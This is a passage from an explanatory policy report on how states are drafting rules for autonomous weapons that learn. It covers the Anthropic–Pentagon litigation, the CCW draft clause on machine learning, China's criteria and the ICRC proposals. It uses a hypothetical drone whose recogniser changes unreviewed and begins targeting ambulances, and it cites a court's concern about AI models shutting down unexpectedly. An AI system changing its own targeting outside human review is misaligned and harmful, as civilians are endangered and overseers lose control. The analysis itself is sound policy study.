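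The evidence favours Anthropic on the risk of hidden changes. Both sides in the California case accepted that a deployed Claude model is static and can't change by itself, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it for use. B lacks an arrangement like this. The limit on autonomous weapons was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

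The Pentagon has a better case on the contract. A commander can't plan around a tool if its permitted uses depend on a phone call to a company during a battle. But testers and legal reviewers should want to hear a maker's warning that its product isn't fit for a particular use. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and added that other suppliers had never raised them. If the Pentagon built an autonomous weapon around an AI model, its directive would normally require senior officials to approve it, and those officials could ask for evidence that the maker was wrong.

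Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the designation and the wider bans. She said the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

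Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

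## What rules are states drafting for weapons that learn?

States are drafting shared rules mainly through the CCW expert group. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on elements for an international instrument. It worked from a rolling text that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025 contains a clause on machine learning.

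### The clause on machine learning

Two provisions in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 matter most for weapons that learn. The first is mandatory and doesn't mention learning. It prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under the second, states "should" make sure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is one of five measures the text recommends to ensure human judgment and control.

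The learning clause uses the word "should", which makes it a recommendation. If states turned this text into a treaty, a government would break the law by ignoring the ban but not by ignoring the learning clause.

The text doesn't define "mission parameters", which most naturally means the limits a commander sets before launch, such as the area, the duration and the types of target. Suppose a commander sends munition B, the imaginary drone whose recogniser changes after every sortie with no human check, to attack military vehicles along a road until noon. B has classified ambulances as military vehicles since last night's update. The road, the deadline and the words "military vehicles" are unchanged, so on this reading B has not modified its mission parameters. But the recogniser determines what "military vehicles" means in practice, so one could argue that changing it changes the parameter.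 That reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but a government that wanted to field B could plausibly adopt the narrower one.

The clause also doesn't define "significantly" or specify whether to measure a change by its size or by the harm it could do. An update that changes the recogniser's answer on only one test scene in 3,000 is small by the first measure, but it could do serious harm if that scene shows an ambulance.

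B may also be exempt because the clause refers to "real-time" learning and B's weights change only between flights. But the word "including" makes real-time learning an example of what the clause covers, so slower learning isn't necessarily exempt. A lawyer might also argue that the launch-site computer, not the weapon, made the change. This argument is weak because the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components, which could include the computer.

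Retraining between missions, by contrast, seems to satisfy the clause, because engineers intervene when they train a new version and load it. That is reasonable if they test the new version, but the clause doesn't require a test, so installing an untested update on 500 drones would also count as intervention.

Another recommendation in the December text covers some of what the learning clause misses. Under it, states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This would apply to the change that led B to attack ambulances, and to a bad update that engineers loaded by hand. But the recommendation doesn't require the review to happen before the weapon's next flight. Drafters could close most of this gap by adding that no such change takes effect until a person has reviewed it.

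### Munitions A and B under the draft

Munition A never updates its recogniser, so it satisfies the learning clause automatically. The ban is harder to apply because it depends on where people use the weapon:

| | Clause on learning ("should") | Ban on effects that people can't anticipate and limit |
|---|---|---|
| A on a road like those in its tests | Satisfied | Probably doesn't apply |
| A in snow that nobody tested it in, near civilians | Satisfied | May apply |
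| B over a fenced park containing only tanks | Depends on what "mission parameters" means | Probably doesn't apply |
| B on a road that ambulances use | Depends on what "mission parameters" means | Probably applies |

The ban produces more sensible results in these cases, although it does not mention learning. It would let an army use B where B cannot harm civilians, and it could stop an army from using A where A's test results are no longer a good guide to its behavior.

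The ban does not specify how much commanders must foresee. In a United Nations (2026) transcript from the group's final week, Singapore's delegate pointed out that the law does not demand perfect prediction, and that lawyers judge a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. A state could therefore argue that B normally hits military vehicles and that hitting the ambulance was an aberration. That argument would be fairly convincing after one accident with a well-tested weapon, but it is less so for B because nobody has tested the version that flew.

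The ban also covers only use. A separate paragraph in the December text would have had states refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September 2026, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Keeping the paragraph would probably not have stopped anyone from building B, because an army can use B lawfully over the tank park.

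### What changed in the final week

By the final week, the draft clause allowed a modification if a human had "executed or authorized" it. Israel objected to this, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that lawful updates may take place without anyone taking part at the time, within legal and technical limits that people set in advance. Israel wanted the clause to rule out only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL".

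Israel has a point about harmless updates, since it would be absurd to make an officer approve each steering correction a drone makes in a strong wind. But Israel's wording would also remove the human check on dangerous updates. States must already avoid violating IHL, so the clause would add almost nothing, and an army might discover that B's update was unlawful only after B had hit an ambulance. Drafters could instead exempt navigation and keep the human check for changes to what a weapon treats as a target.

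The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because "authorized" doesn't specify when a person must give permission or what they must know. On the first day of a war, an officer could sign a form authorising all of B's future updates before anyone knows what they will be.

On 3 September the chair explained that the draft now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. This is a slight improvement, because "material" usually means important enough to affect a decision, which puts the focus on consequences. It is still unclear whether a change to one ambulance scene in 3,000 would be material.

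The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Shortly before that, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36D, apparently the final form of the learning clause, does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. Other states don't have to accept this reading. But under it, if recognising targets also counts as such a function, B could keep learning as long as its written orders stayed the same.

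Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures on the list were obligations. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details varying by case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances. Norway praised the chair's proposed opening sentence for the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have been necessary for consensus, but an officer deciding whether to ground B would not find an answer in it.

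A dispute about timing matters more for B than the delegates' long argument over "control" and "judgment". One proposal would have let people exercise control indirectly if they determined from an attack's expected effects that it would comply with the law. Norway feared that a decision before launch would then be enough, even though the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate added that a commander could satisfy the rule by making that decision in good faith, whatever power they had over the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed a stricter rule, and Singapore replied that air defence may leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. Norway answered that it wanted people to be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires them to make one, and wasn't asking for constant control.

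Norway's approach suits both cases. A crew defending a base from rockets can make most of its judgments before switching the gun to automatic. B's commander has plenty of time to reassess the weapon during the night between flights, if someone has tested the update.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore an explicit limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped because "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway described the limit as a practical way to make people reauthorise a weapon from time to time. Each B explodes in its first attack, so a limit of ten engagements per munition would never take effect. For B, the limit would have to apply to all the munitions that share an update process.

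Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The United States and Russia reportedly deleted the phrase "predictable and reliable". This may be the most serious loss for rules on weapons that learn, because an army would have struggled to show that B was either had the phrase stayed.

### China's five conditions

China has singled out learning more explicitly than most states. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, modelled on the treaty against blinding lasers. Such a weapon has five characteristics:

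- It carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Humans do not intervene or exercise control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario and the target.
- It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China calls the last characteristic "evolution". B arguably has it, since nobody expected it to start attacking ambulances. B is also lethal, and it operates without human intervention when it selects its own targets. But an operator with a working radio link can abort its attack, and B ignores vehicles that score below its threshold, so it doesn't kill regardless of the target. B therefore falls outside the proposed ban, which applies only to weapons with all five characteristics.

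Under China's criteria, a manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. Lawfare similarly notes that a failsafe for shutting a weapon down would exclude it.

China's proposal would outlaw hardly anything that isn't already unlawful. One of its five conditions concerns indiscriminate killing, and IHL already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they learn. The other four conditions only narrow that category. The proposal's main effect might be political, since governments could announce a ban without giving up any weapon they were likely to want.

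Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the list leaves China free to develop a wide range of autonomous weapons. According to Mako, China kept the requirement to meet all five conditions unchanged in its contributions to the expert group through 2025.

China's two categories also leave out some weapons. An "acceptable" weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. If jamming cuts the link to B, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer qualifies as acceptable. But it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it doesn't kill regardless of the target.

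"Evolution" could be a useful separate test, and China encourages more specific criteria for it. The drafters would have to decide whose expectations a weapon must exceed to meet the test. If the weapon's maker warned in the manual that it might learn to attack anything, nothing it did would exceed the maker's expectations. A better test would compare the weapon's current behaviour with the behaviour that testers approved.

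### Banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC has taken a different approach since 2021, when it called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban could cover B without requiring proof that B can't be switched off or that it kills indiscriminately. It could also cover a fixed weapon that nobody has tested properly.

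Some states have proposed similar bans. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), a group of ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted to prohibit weapons lacking "sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". Brazil, Mexico and Chile wanted prohibitions to include weapons too complex for a human to understand or explain.

Explainability is the hardest of these standards to apply. Even when a network is frozen, people can't tell from its weights why it gave an answer, so a strict version might ban A as well as B. A looser version could accept an explanation of how the weapon behaves in tests, but that is close to requiring predictability. Predictability seems the better basis for a ban, because the weapon's behavior is what endangers civilians.

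Before the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed that a future treaty also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restrict all others to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that description, but a bakery van does not, even if it becomes a military target because soldiers use it to carry ammunition. The ICRC told the group that this restriction greatly reduces the risk of striking civilian objects.

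On B, as with any limit on target type, a part of the weapon that doesn't learn would have to enforce this restriction.

### Why the United States and Russia resist new binding rules

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, identifies three recurring arguments in American statements to the expert group. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards of control could put a force at a disadvantage against enemies who don't follow them. The third is that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain accountable for it whatever its software does. The United States also objects that no single standard can suit every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition flying over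 a city.

The argument from existing law is partly right, because a commander who knowingly launches an untested version of B on a road that ambulances use probably breaches the existing duty of precaution. But existing law doesn't specify how long a commander may rely on a test after the software has changed. A new rule could set that limit without requiring the same level of human input for every weapon.

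The worry about enemies applies to most arms control, and the usual answer is a treaty that binds them too. Such a treaty works only if each side can check the other's compliance, which would be difficult here because a manufacturer can turn on learning with an ordinary software update. This worry seems the strongest of the three arguments against a strict rule on learning. It is a weaker objection to testing one's own updates, because testing also protects an army from munitions that miss their targets or hit its own vehicles.

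People remain accountable in principle, as the United States insists, but B's commander might escape conviction at the ICC because nobody knew how dangerous the latest update was. Mako and Al-Thani fear that the flexible American standard could become "more formal than substantive" without safeguards such as minimum review protocols.

Russia made some of the same points after the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions or bans. The delegate also argued that such weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should choose its own form of it.

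The claim about reducing harm is hard to check without published figures on how often drones' software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Leaving the form of control to each state would also make the principle hard to enforce. A government could decide that people control B because they wrote its update rule, and no other state could show that the government had broken an agreed standard.

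### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states took up the expert group's report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. JURIST reports that during the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the CCW.

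Even if a few of the 98 don't belong to the CCW, the rest are a large majority of its 128 member states. But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

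The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and Switzerland's foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument.

The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the result a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the issues would not resolve those left open in the group's last week.

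Switzerland is right that the conference could not have agreed on more while the United States and Russia objected. The critics are also right to worry about delay, because armies can change software much faster than diplomats can revise a text. If its army updated B every night, B would go through about 730 versions during the new two-year mandate.

Leaving the text's legal status open could make its wording stricter or weaker. Governments that expect a voluntary framework may accept stricter language on learning, since it would not bind them. Those that fear a treaty may weaken each clause in case it becomes law. The last-minute deletions in September, from a text that was also non-binding, suggest that fear of a treaty may be the stronger influence.

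States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States and Russia could not then block the text, but they would not have to join. In November 2025, 156 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution urging the group to complete its elements, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. China says it supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

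In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a SIPRI researcher argues that policymakers are considering a range of options, not just a treaty or nothing. American officers, for example, must follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, even though it is not a treaty. A government could likewise order its forces to test every change to a target recogniser before the next launch, without waiting for the expert group to finish.
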